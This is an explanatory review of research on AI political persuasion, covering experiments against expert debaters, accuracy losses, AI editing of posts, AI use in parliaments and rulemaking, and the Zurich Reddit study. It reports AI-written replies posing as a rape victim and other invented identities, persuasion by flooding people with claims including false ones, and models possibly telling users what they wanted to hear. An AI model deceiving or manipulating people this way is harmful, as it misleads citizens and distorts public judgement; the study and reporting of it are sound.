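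The researchers tried hard to give the humans a fair chance. They held a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth to compete. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten issues, and the researchers paid them to prepare and offered £1,000 to the best performer. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

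| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

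No individual human seems to have matched the AI. The highest individual estimate, for a coached debater, was 9.9 percentage points, 4 points below the AI's. Of the people who initially opposed a stance, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different groups of human persuaders.

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and showed them what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After coaching, they wrote longer messages with about 50% more factual claims, but their improvement of 1.0 pp could easily be due to chance. Compared only with the AI in the same experiment, the debaters trailed by 6.0 pp before coaching and 4.1 pp after. The 4.6 in the table comes from an analysis that pools three experiments.

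### Thirty-seven claims in fourteen minutes

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether this volume explained the AI's success by adding a version that had to write at human length and speed. Its replies averaged 55 words and took 92 seconds, and it made only about 12 claims per conversation. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 percentage points and a margin of about 1.7 either way. If the AI had won by choosing better arguments or being more charming, it should have kept some of its lead under these limits. Participants' ratings of their partner also suggest that volume explained the lead. The limits lowered the AI's ratings by about 12 points out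 of 100 for the strength of its arguments and how much people felt they had learned, but by only six or seven for how enjoyable it was and how well people felt understood.

Across 13 groups and conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in average effect, but other factors probably mattered too. The published figures imply that coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation. The slowed AI made more than twice as many but was only as persuasive as the debaters, so each of their claims presumably had more effect. The experiment also changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more. Someone who waits 92 seconds for a reply has time to think of an objection, which they may not have if they receive 294 words at once.

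Hackenburg and colleagues offer three reasons why more claims might persuade people better, but their data do not distinguish between them. Each claim might add a little. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person cares about. Or people might take the sheer number of claims as a sign of a strong case. Which explanation is right affects whether this is manipulation. If a florist worries about deliveries, and the 23rd claim she reads is that vans are exempt from the charge, she has received a relevant reason. If she instead loses track and decides that anyone with so many facts must be right, the AI has exploited a mental shortcut, which El-Sayed and colleagues' definition treats as manipulative.

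She might also be wrong to believe the claim about vans. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). So even if the AI's method looked like rational persuasion, participants mostly failed to reject the false evidence. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Checking each claim separately also misses true statements that mislead by omission, such as the traffic forecast that left out the ring road.

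### The levers of persuasion and their cost in accuracy

The instruction to provide information came from an earlier and larger study with the same lead author, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*. The researchers tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. They varied the models, their training and their instructions to see what made an AI more persuasive, then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims.

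| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the model's initial training | +1.6 pp | Better, where later training was the same |
| A newer version of OpenAI's GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 pp | 12.5 points fewer accurate claims |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with only "be as persuasive as you can" | +2.3 pp | Worse; in the newer GPT-4o, 62% accurate against 78% with other instructions |
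| Picking replies by predicted persuasiveness (open models) | +2.3 pp | 2.2 points fewer accurate claims |
| Training on successful conversations (open models) | +0.3 pp, possibly chance | 4.9 points more accurate claims |
| Tailoring arguments to the person | +0.4 pp | No separate figure |

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction. The Habermas Machine chooses among its drafts in much the same way, but it predicts endorsement instead of persuasion. Selecting replies by predicted persuasion raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 to 9 percentage points, which at least matched the effect of an older version of GPT-4o. A campaign group without a large budget could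 therefore build a strong persuader, and a company's restrictions on its own models would not prevent this.

Tailoring arguments to each participant had less effect than many people fear. The researchers gave models a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also age, party and other personal details. No method of tailoring added more than 1 percentage point. The mayor might therefore not lose much by giving drivers and cyclists the same argument, and she could not defend telling them different things anyway.

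On average, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would produce an effect of 15.9 pp, or 26.5 pp among people who started out opposed. The AI would make about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent, or six or seven, would be inaccurate, compared with about one in the average condition.

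The false claims themselves probably don't persuade people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, models become less accurate because, when pressed for more facts, they run out of ones they know reliably. This loss of accuracy may also be avoidable, since training on successful conversations made models more accurate and no less persuasive.

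### How long the change lasts

In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up the experiments with experts by asking participants to rate the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 did so.

| | Right after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
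| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp (−1.1 to 1.9) |

The brackets give the range of plausible values. The AI's effect was still detectable but had shrunk by six-sevenths. The humans' effect had also shrunk, possibly to zero. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, so it is somewhat weaker evidence than the main results. It does make it less likely that people simply told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, because few would keep that up for months.

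Whether the fading matters depends on when people vote. A resident who talks to the city's AI the day before a referendum votes while most of the effect remains, whereas a conversation the previous winter would probably make little difference to her vote. An accusation that the AI manipulated her would still stand if she changed her mind back after voting.

### Changing minds and getting signatures

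Officials often learn what the public thinks from petitions and letters, so it matters whether AI can get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI systems ask British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. Signing meant going to a separate website and entering a name and an email address. The share of people who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher in the first experiment, and 19.7 points higher in the second, than among people who had chatted about something else.

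The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Telling the AI to supply facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised the share of people who signed by 16.2 percentage points. A mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points. In both experiments, the researchers found no correlation between how much a version of the AI changed opinions and how much it affected signing. They could have missed a moderate correlation, because they tested only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other.

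Opinions also changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. If the city's AI encouraged supporters of the charge to write in, the council could receive a thousand more letters even though no resident had changed their mind. A councillor who used letters to gauge opinion would be misled, even if every letter were sincere.

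In the fourth experiment with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues (the 2026 team that tested the debaters) gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, when participants received another £1, the researchers could no longer detect either effect.

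### A ballot measure and a one-minute advertisement

A study by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in December 2025, came closer to a real policy vote by having chatbots argue for or against a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that the chatbots shifted views on the measure by roughly 10 to 14 points on average, but shifted American voters' views of presidential candidates by only about two to four points. People may hold weaker opinions about a measure they have barely considered than about a candidate they have watched for years, and a congestion charge is probably more like the measure.

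Much of the persuasive effect again seemed to come from facts. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* reports that the chatbots lost more than half their persuasive power when the researchers stopped them from using facts and evidence. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so concealment cannot explain the effect. If manipulation has to be covert, this was not manipulation, though participants could still have believed false claims.

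An AI's advantage over humans also depends on which humans it faces and in what medium. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, in a survey experiment with 5,267 participants that covered immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The chatbot was no more persuasive than the advertisements. This doesn't contradict the experiments with debaters, because the debaters could not use video or a professional script. But the result would matter to a campaign deciding how to spend its money, because advertisements reach people who would never choose to discuss the minimum wage with a chatbot.

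### Influence when nobody asked the AI to persuade

The AI had a side to argue in all of these experiments. A mayor might instead ask it for an even-handed comparison, but the AI may still change people's minds. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx tested whether ordinary conversations with AI change opinions in a desirable way. They needed a standard for "desirable" that did not depend on anyone's politics, and chose the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens receives balanced briefing materials, discusses the issue in small groups and questions competing experts. The organisers survey the participants' opinions before and after. People who disagree about taxes might still agree that this is a fair way to change one's mind about them.

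The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed one of 12 groups of proposals, such as tax reform or emissions targets, with the AI as a discussion partner, and the rest talked about travel. The policy conversations lasted about ten minutes, and afterwards 44 per cent of participants said the AI had changed their views.

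When people discussed a proposal with an AI, their opinions tended to move in the same direction as those of participants in a deliberative poll on it. The correlation held both for American policy issues and for questions about how chatbots should behave, but it did not appear among people who had discussed travel. The six models had similar effects, even though participants rated them quite differently for accuracy and enjoyment.

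However, opinions did not converge after conversations with AI. On the American policy questions, the spread of opinion grew by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 10 after the conversations, while it shrank by 0.13 in the polls. The gap between Democrats and Republicans did not measurably change after the conversations, while it narrowed by 0.31 in the polls. There is stronger evidence that AI failed to bring people together as the polls did than that it widened disagreement, because the difference from the travel group could be due to chance.

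Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, though they did not test this. Another possible reason is that people in a deliberative poll meet someone who disagrees with them, whereas people talking privately with an AI do not. When a driver has to explain her objection to a neighbour with an asthmatic child, both may soften their views.

### Why moving in the right direction is not enough

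Very different changes in individual views can produce the same average. Suppose that four residents rate the charge 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, which averages 5. After a deliberative poll they rate it 4, 5, 6 and 7. After talking to an AI they rate it 2, 4, 7 and 9. The average rises to 5.5 in both cases, so the AI matches the poll on this measure. But the poll brought the residents closer together, while the AI made the two supporters keener and did not change the opponents' ratings.

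People can also reach the same opinion for bad reasons. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt accept that models could move users in the "right" direction by giving faulty arguments or only one side. The invented survey about nine in ten neighbours would score well on this measure if a deliberative poll would also have increased support for the charge. The measure compares people's final opinions, whereas most definitions of manipulation concern how those opinions were changed.

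A correlation across 65 proposals could also hide one bad case. An AI might follow the polls on 64 proposals and push the other way on the one that affected its developer's profits, and the correlation would hardly change. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large individual differences one by one, especially those that would materially benefit the company behind the model. Such a case is plausible because half of the 12 groups of proposals concern chatbots.

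The models may also have agreed with the polls because they had learned from published accounts of the arguments and results, since the polls took place before the companies released these models. If so, they might do less well on a new local issue such as the congestion charge, for which no such account exists.

The comparison still has some use, because it would be worrying if AI moved people in the opposite direction from deliberative polls, and these models mostly did not. The researchers warn developers against training models to match the polls, because the benchmark can detect some problems but was not meant to define good influence. A model rewarded for matching the polls could do so by dishonest means.

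### When AI rewrites what people say

An AI can also affect a policy debate by helping people write. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) measured how AI edits shift the stance of people's posts in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They gave nine models human-written texts on 13 topics to edit and told them to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. Software then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with typical texts on each side.

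The main analysis included only rewrites that stayed on the writer's side of the issue, so it measured changes in how strongly the posts took a position. For example, a resident might write that the charge could help with pollution, the AI might turn this into a call for everyone to support the charge, and she might post the new version because she still agrees with all of it.

When Google's Gemma model improved Twitter posts, it made them more favourable towards every topic except atheism. The topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so the tilt may partly reflect a preference for positive wording rather than a political leaning. The opinions models gave when asked only roughly predicted how they would edit. For instance, the models expressed positive views of atheism but tended to make posts about it more negative. An audit that only asked the city's AI for its opinion of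 the charge could therefore miss a slant in its editing.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also used a mathematical model to show how small edits might add up. Each person's opinion is a weighted average of the view they started with and the views they see in other people's posts. The weight on the original view, λ, measures stubbornness. The AI edits every post, moving it part of the way towards a position that the AI treats as neutral, and m is the fraction of the distance that remains. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence between people is balanced, the final shift in average opinion is the effect of a single round of editing multiplied by

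(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

Suppose average support for the charge is 40 out of 100, the AI's neutral position is 80, and each edit closes a tenth of the gap, so m = 0.9. One round of editing makes the average post look 4 points more favourable. If λ is 0.3, the multiplier is 0.7 / 0.37, about 1.9, and average opinion eventually rises by 7.6 points. If people are more stubborn (λ = 0.6), it rises by only 2.5 points.

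In simulations based on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with 60 per cent of them using the AI, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the initial tilt. That figure depends heavily on how stubborn people are. The effect faded in the follow-up to the expert experiments, which suggests that people drift back towards their old opinions after one conversation, but in this model they keep receiving edited posts.

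Software scored these posts, and readers might not notice the same differences. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) used human judges. For the study, 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help, and 11,091 readers rated them without knowing which were which. The paper reports that AI help distorted how readers saw the writers and their opinions. According to the paper, if posts misrepresent people's political positions, the public may get a false idea of what other people think. A council reading AI-polished letters about the charge could misjudge residents' views in the same way.

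The company that runs an AI can also introduce a slant with a single sentence. On the social network X, the AI model Grok adds context to users' posts through a feature called "Explain this post". Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated the feature from X's published instructions and applied it to 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. For pro-choice posts, 35 per cent of Grok's statements supported the writer's position. For pro-life posts, more than half did. The researchers then removed the instructions one at a time. When they removed the one that told Grok to challenge mainstream narratives, the imbalance was no longer statistically detectable. That instruction does not mention abortion, so someone reading it would have had trouble predicting this effect. The sample was small and covered one topic.

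### From a paid conversation to a council or a referendum

Random assignment makes these experiments good evidence that the conversations changed people's answers, and that the AI changed them more than the human persuaders in the studies did. The experiments do not show how many people would have such a conversation without being paid. Suppose that 100,000 people are about to vote and 52,000 of them oppose the charge. If one opponent in 25 has a long talk with the city's AI and one in ten of those changes sides, the charge gains 208 votes and still loses. To win, the AI would have to talk to more than 20,000 opponents. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest in their petition study that the main obstacle to AI persuasion may be getting people's attention at all. Field evidence is needed to tell whether such effects appear outside studies.

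In a council the AI may already have that attention. If it briefs all eleven members and the vote stands at six to five against, changing one member's mind is enough to reverse the result. But councillors have colleagues and staff to consult, a party to consider and voters to answer to, while participants in these experiments lost nothing by agreeing with a stranger and did not have to defend a new opinion in public. Many councillors also know the subject. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 pp among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 pp among those who knew less, so knowledge seems to help a little.

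Participants also heard only one side. In a referendum, opponents of the charge could use the same AI, and two equally persuasive campaigns might largely cancel each other out. In the paper on expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could then pass to the companies that supply the AI, since they can decide which positions their models will argue for.

The AI also did not design any of the policies it argued for. In the expert experiments, the debaters had picked the ten stances because they expected to argue them well. A Proposer could choose a policy partly because it was easy to defend, and so might be more persuasive than these results suggest. But 37 accurate claims might be harder to find for a charge that no city has tried.

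The conversations took place between strangers, in text. A councillor may trust a colleague she has known for ten years more than any chatbot. She may also come to trust an AI that has given her good advice every working day for a year. A 14-minute conversation with a stranger cannot show how much either kind of trust affects persuasion, and the researchers do not know whether repeated conversations would sustain an effect or weaken it.

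## Field evidence from officials, legislatures and public debate

Some politicians already consult an AI regularly. Mediafax's *Politicienii folosesc inteligența artificială pentru discursuri și legi fără să spună alegătorilor*, a Romanian news article, reports that in August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, revealed that he often asked ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a "second opinion" on political questions. Kristersson volunteered this information, whereas most other evidence about AI in government comes from journalists, lawsuits or software that recognises AI prose.

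### AI prose in parliaments

*Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,209 written statements to the UK Parliament, mostly ministers' announcements, and 13,565 motions in the Swedish parliament, which are members' proposals for parliamentary action. The texts date from 2021 to April 2026.

To build a detector, the researchers took 1,400 texts in each language from before chatbots were widely available. They had an AI summarise each one and then write a new text from the summary. The detector gives each word or pair of words a weight based on how much more often it occurs in the AI versions than in the originals. It classes a text as AI-written if the weights add up to zero or more. The table shows the share of texts flagged as a whole and the share with at least one flagged paragraph.

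| UK, year | Whole statement | Any paragraph | Sweden, session | Whole motion | Any paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.1% | 2.4% | | | |
| 2022 | 0.1% | 3.5% | 2021–22 | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 0.1% | 4.4% | 2022–23 | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| 2024 | 0.3% | 6.1% | 2023–24 | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| 2025 | 0.2% | 8.1% | 2024–25 | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| 2026, to April | 2.1% | 15.5% | 2025–26 | 6.5% | 9.4% |

The earliest figure for each country shows how often the detector raises false alarms, because hardly anyone in politics was using a language model then. The detector made one mistake per country on whole texts and was less reliable on single paragraphs. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so most of the 3.5 per cent of British statements flagged that year were probably false alarms too. Even allowing for these false alarms, the rise by 2026 is large.

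Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* puts the latest Swedish figure for AI-assisted motions at about 300 out of roughly 3,000. Suvanto and colleagues searched every text for words such as "ChatGPT" and "language model" and found none that disclosed AI use. Euronews' *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026) brought the study wide attention in September, although the study covered neither speeches nor bills.

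The Economist's *AI-written speeches are taking over politics* used Pangram, a commercial detector, to estimate that AI drafts one in ten of the words spoken in British parliamentary debates, up from almost none in 2024. Pangram flagged Australian and Canadian members' speeches at three times the British rate. More than half of British MPs barely use AI for speeches, but Pangram flagged three-quarters of the heaviest user's contributions over the past year. Ministers and party leaders, who have better speechwriting teams, rarely seem to use it. The article also cites an analysis that found AI text in a third of the laws proposed in Norway's legislature, though this text could range from a tidied sentence to a complete bill.

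A detector cannot show who used the AI or what for. An MP may have told the AI exactly what to argue, or asked it what to think about an issue such as dentistry and read out the answer. An aide may have used it without telling the MP, or a lobby group may have supplied the paragraph. A quarter of one MP's speeches appeared to be AI-written. He denied using AI at work, but said that he and his parliamentary assistant joked about how often the assistant's writing used phrases typical of AI. The assistant may have used these phrases without AI, since people can pick up phrases from what they read.

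Detectors also miss the use that matters most for persuasion. If Kristersson asks a chatbot for a second opinion, changes his mind and writes the speech himself, the speech contains no AI prose to detect. According to Mediafax, Jan Riise, the Swedish Greens' spokesman on AI, distinguishes between using AI for research and asking it to write a whole proposal. He thinks politicians should say when they use AI. The distinction is sensible, but using AI for research may influence a politician more than using it for ghostwriting, because she may do the research before she has decided what she wants.

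The main argument for using AI in this way is that it saves time. Sarah Hall, a Labour MP and one of the heavier users, told The Economist that every half hour saved on a speech is another half hour for her constituents. With AI, a member with two assistants can also produce a competent motion on a subject that would otherwise need a ministry's staff. However, British voters strongly disapprove of politicians who use AI to write. In polling for The Economist, they objected most to its use in speeches, followed by policy papers. According to LBC's *Are politicians allowed to use AI?*, parliamentary rules do not ban the practice, so MPs who keep quiet about it to avoid annoying voters break no rule.

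### A regulation and its reasons from the same machine

The US Department of Transportation plans to have AI write rules and the case for them. ProPublica's *Trump administration plans to write regulations using AI* (2026) draws on department records and interviews with six staff members. In December 2025 the department showed its staff a version of Google's Gemini that could produce a proposed rule in minutes or seconds. "We want good enough," said Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, according to notes of a meeting. He wanted rules to go from idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days.

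Writing regulations faster would be valuable, since a complex federal regulation can take months or years to write, and a useful safety rule can't protect people while it is still a draft. Federal agencies have also used AI for years to translate documents, analyse data and sort public comments. But the department's rules keep aircraft flying and prevent gas pipelines from exploding, and some staff asked why it would give the job of writing them to a technology known for mistakes.

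Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, explains that under the Administrative Procedure Act an American agency must generally publish a proposal, take public comments and issue a final rule with a detailed legal and policy justification. Courts can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and they often examine the justification closely for errors of fact or logic. Much of that justification appears in the rule's preamble. One staff member recalled that the presenter at the December demonstration called most of what goes into the department's preambles "word salad" and said Gemini could produce it.

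If officials choose a rule and Gemini then writes the preamble, the published reasons may have played no part in the decision. Klenk's definition of manipulation seems to fit such a preamble, because it is meant to get the rule past the public and the courts rather than to reveal why the department wants it. Government lawyers have also written justifications after the fact, but a lawyer who spends three weeks looking for a good reason and finds none can go back and say so. When a model produces a plausible reason in 20 minutes, officials lose that chance to reconsider.

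In this case the department's leaders chose the goal, Gemini was to draft the justification for staff to check, and the public learned of the plan from ProPublica. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished at the time of ProPublica's report. Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by law professor Bridget Dooling, who says that agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings. Someone who wants to challenge a rule because an agency used AI improperly therefore cannot know which rule to challenge.

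*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes an AI tool at the US Treasury, reported by the Treasury itself, that can identify regulations to repeal and draft regulatory documents. The tool is close to a Proposer because it has some part in choosing what to change, though how close depends on its instructions. Searching for rules that mention fax machines is clerical work, but a tool told to find "unnecessary" rules has to judge what is necessary.

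### Fourteen hundred cancelled grants

The fullest public record of officials using an AI's reasons comes from a lawsuit over grants. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes how two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, arrived at the National Endowment for the Humanities in 2025. They gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants and asked of each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

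DOGE terminated more than 1,400 grants on the basis of answers from ChatGPT. ChatGPT had flagged a whaling museum because the museum hoped to create an "inclusive" experience for visitors, and a documentary about the Colfax Massacre because the event had affected Black civil rights. In May 2026 a federal court found the terminations unconstitutional. The government had argued that the exchange with ChatGPT only provided context for the decisions. The court replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and set the criterion, and had then used ChatGPT's rationales to justify ending one grant after another.

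ChatGPT doesn't seem to have persuaded anyone here. The officials had come to cut grants, and they asked whether each one related "at all" to DEI, which made a yes likely. ChatGPT supplied a stated reason for each decision faster than any person could have, and without the objections a human reader might have raised about the whaling museum.

The court could assign responsibility because it could see the question as well as the answers. Later courts may not always be able to see both. If an agency keeps only the finished memo, nobody can tell whether an official asked a neutral or a loaded question. Graham (2026) reports in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* on new guidance about which AI-related materials American agencies should preserve.

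### Thirty-two thousand emails to legislators

AI can also reach officials by email. In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators. Undergraduates wrote half of them and GPT-3, a model that predates ChatGPT, wrote the other half. Each email took a position on guns, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing or taxes. Every legislator received a random mix, and the researchers compared how often each kind got a reply.

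The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians* reports a difference of less than 2 per cent between legislators' response rates to AI-written and human-written letters. The rates were almost identical on guns and health policy, and legislators were slightly more likely to answer the AI's letters on education. The article, by a former member of Congress, concludes that legislators found the AI's letters as credible as those of real people.

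The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The students' emails were not from real constituents either, so the experiment compared two kinds of fake letter. It shows that GPT-3 could replace the students with only a small drop in replies. A reply also shows only that an office thought a letter worth answering, possibly with a standard paragraph. The researchers did not test whether the emails changed any votes.

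Letters can influence a legislator who never reads them. The former congressman recalls that his briefing before a vote usually included a tally of constituents' emails and calls. If someone sent his office 500 invented emails, the tally would be wrong even if none of the emails was convincing. Unlike the signatures in the petition experiments, which came from real people, invented emails give a legislator no information about what the public wants.

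After the experiment, the researchers told the legislators about the deception, and some wrote back to explain why they had been suspicious. Several had ignored emails from people who did not say they lived in the district. Others knew their districts so well that an unfamiliar name made them suspicious. One, from a less affluent area, said that his constituents "write like they talk", so he had taken the more formal letters for spam. Another email raised suspicion because it came from a Rebecca Johnson who was described as "a single father".

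Better models have probably made the clues in the writing less useful, since a current system can easily write informally and keep details consistent, such as whether Rebecca is a mother. Checks on who sent a letter should stay useful for longer because they do not depend on how well it is written. But they are harder in a large district, and they can count against a real constituent who forgets to give her address. Kriner expects legislators to give less weight to the volume of mail and more to polls and town halls. A resident with a genuine complaint but no time to attend a meeting would then lose some influence, even if her representative had never received a fake letter.

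Federal agencies face the same problem, because they must take public comments on proposed rules and a single proposal can attract hundreds of thousands. Some agencies are building AI tools to sort the comments. An AI could therefore write a rule, other AIs could comment on it, and another could summarise the comments for the agency. Ascher notes that ProPublica's reporting on the transportation department already includes the idea that staff would oversee "AI-to-AI interactions".

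### The undisclosed test on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI on members of the public who did not know they were in an experiment. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write replies to posts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. They posted the replies from anonymous accounts.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) writes that the accounts seem to have changed people's minds at a rate in the 98th percentile of the forum's users. GPT-4o had reached only about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's own test, in which contractors rated arguments like those posted on the forum. Linch suggests that laboratory tests may understate what a model can do. The two tests also measured different things, since a contractor can rate an argument highly without changing her mind.

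The accounts also benefited from false identities. In various replies the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Readers may reasonably give a rape victim's account of the law more weight than a stranger's opinion, but this victim was invented, so the 98th percentile is not a measure of how good the AI's arguments were. The identities count as manipulation under most of the definitions that the invented survey failed, because they were false, hidden and designed to exploit trust.

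The researchers scrapped the study after a backlash. The forum's users had agreed to argue with other people, but not to be research subjects or to receive confessions from software. Some may have shared painful experiences of their own in reply to software posing as a rape victim. Telling them afterwards, as Kreps and Kriner told their participants, would not have undone that.

Linch accepts that the test was unethical, but thinks this makes it a better guide to the real world, since people who want to manipulate others with AI will not follow a university's rules either. This is a fair criticism of laboratory experiments, where researchers usually have to tell participants the truth at some stage. The results are still weak evidence, because an abandoned study does not get the scrutiny of a published one. People on the forum are also unusually easy to persuade, since everyone who posts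 there has asked to hear the other side.

### Why large effects are hard to find in real politics

After the American midterm elections in November, Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs that campaigns were winning with AI persuasion and found almost none, even though anyone can pay to use an AI that out-argues champion debaters in experiments.

Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of this spending and lost badly, and polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than their polls. A few campaigns used chatbots to discuss politics with voters by text message. One campaign reported that only 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10 to 20 per cent of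 those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

Foreign influence operations have also had little success. OpenAI's first report on covert campaigns that used its models described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli concludes that experiments measure "easy-mode persuasion", in which participants have signed up for a long conversation, may not hold their views strongly and treat the AI as a trustworthy source.

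Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks that attention is the main obstacle. He cites Zhongren Chen and colleagues, who compared a chatbot with campaign advertisements and estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 by traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. At those prices, $1 million would persuade roughly 13,000 to 21,000 voters with AI instead of 10,000. The difference could decide a close race, but it is much smaller than the near-zero cost of generating text would suggest.

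Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), who ran the experiments, are on the other side. Their *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, the first version of the paper on debaters and canvassers, reported that AI's advantage extended to real donations, which are harder to dismiss as politeness than changed survey answers. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes their view that the remaining question is "how, where, and on whose behalf this capability will be exercised".

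The two sets of findings may not conflict, because a chatbot could be as persuasive as the experiments found and still make no visible difference to an election. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that in the American election experiment about one participant in 25 switched their voting intention after talking to a chatbot. Suppose that a campaign texts 100,000 voters, 1.7 per cent reply, and the chatbot persuades one in 25 of those to switch sides. Those 68 people each take a vote from one candidate and give it to the other, so the margin changes by 136 votes, or about 0.14 of a percentage point. This estimate is generous, because many of those who reply will leave quickly and, as David Rand, a senior author of the experiment, points out, intentions are not votes. No poll could detect even this change.

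The evidence from advertisements is weaker than it looks. Most of the worrying experimental results concern conversation, and viewers cannot question an AI-generated advertisement. In the large British study of 19 models, according to Simon, conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than single messages. The Republicans might also have lost by more without their advertisements. Elections differ in so many ways that we can learn little about any one of them from a four-point polling error.

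Competing messages, which the experiments left out, probably explain some of the gap. One party paid for nine-tenths of the AI advertisements, so rival AI advertisements can't have cancelled each other out. If anything offset their effect, it was ordinary campaigning, news and voters' existing loyalties.

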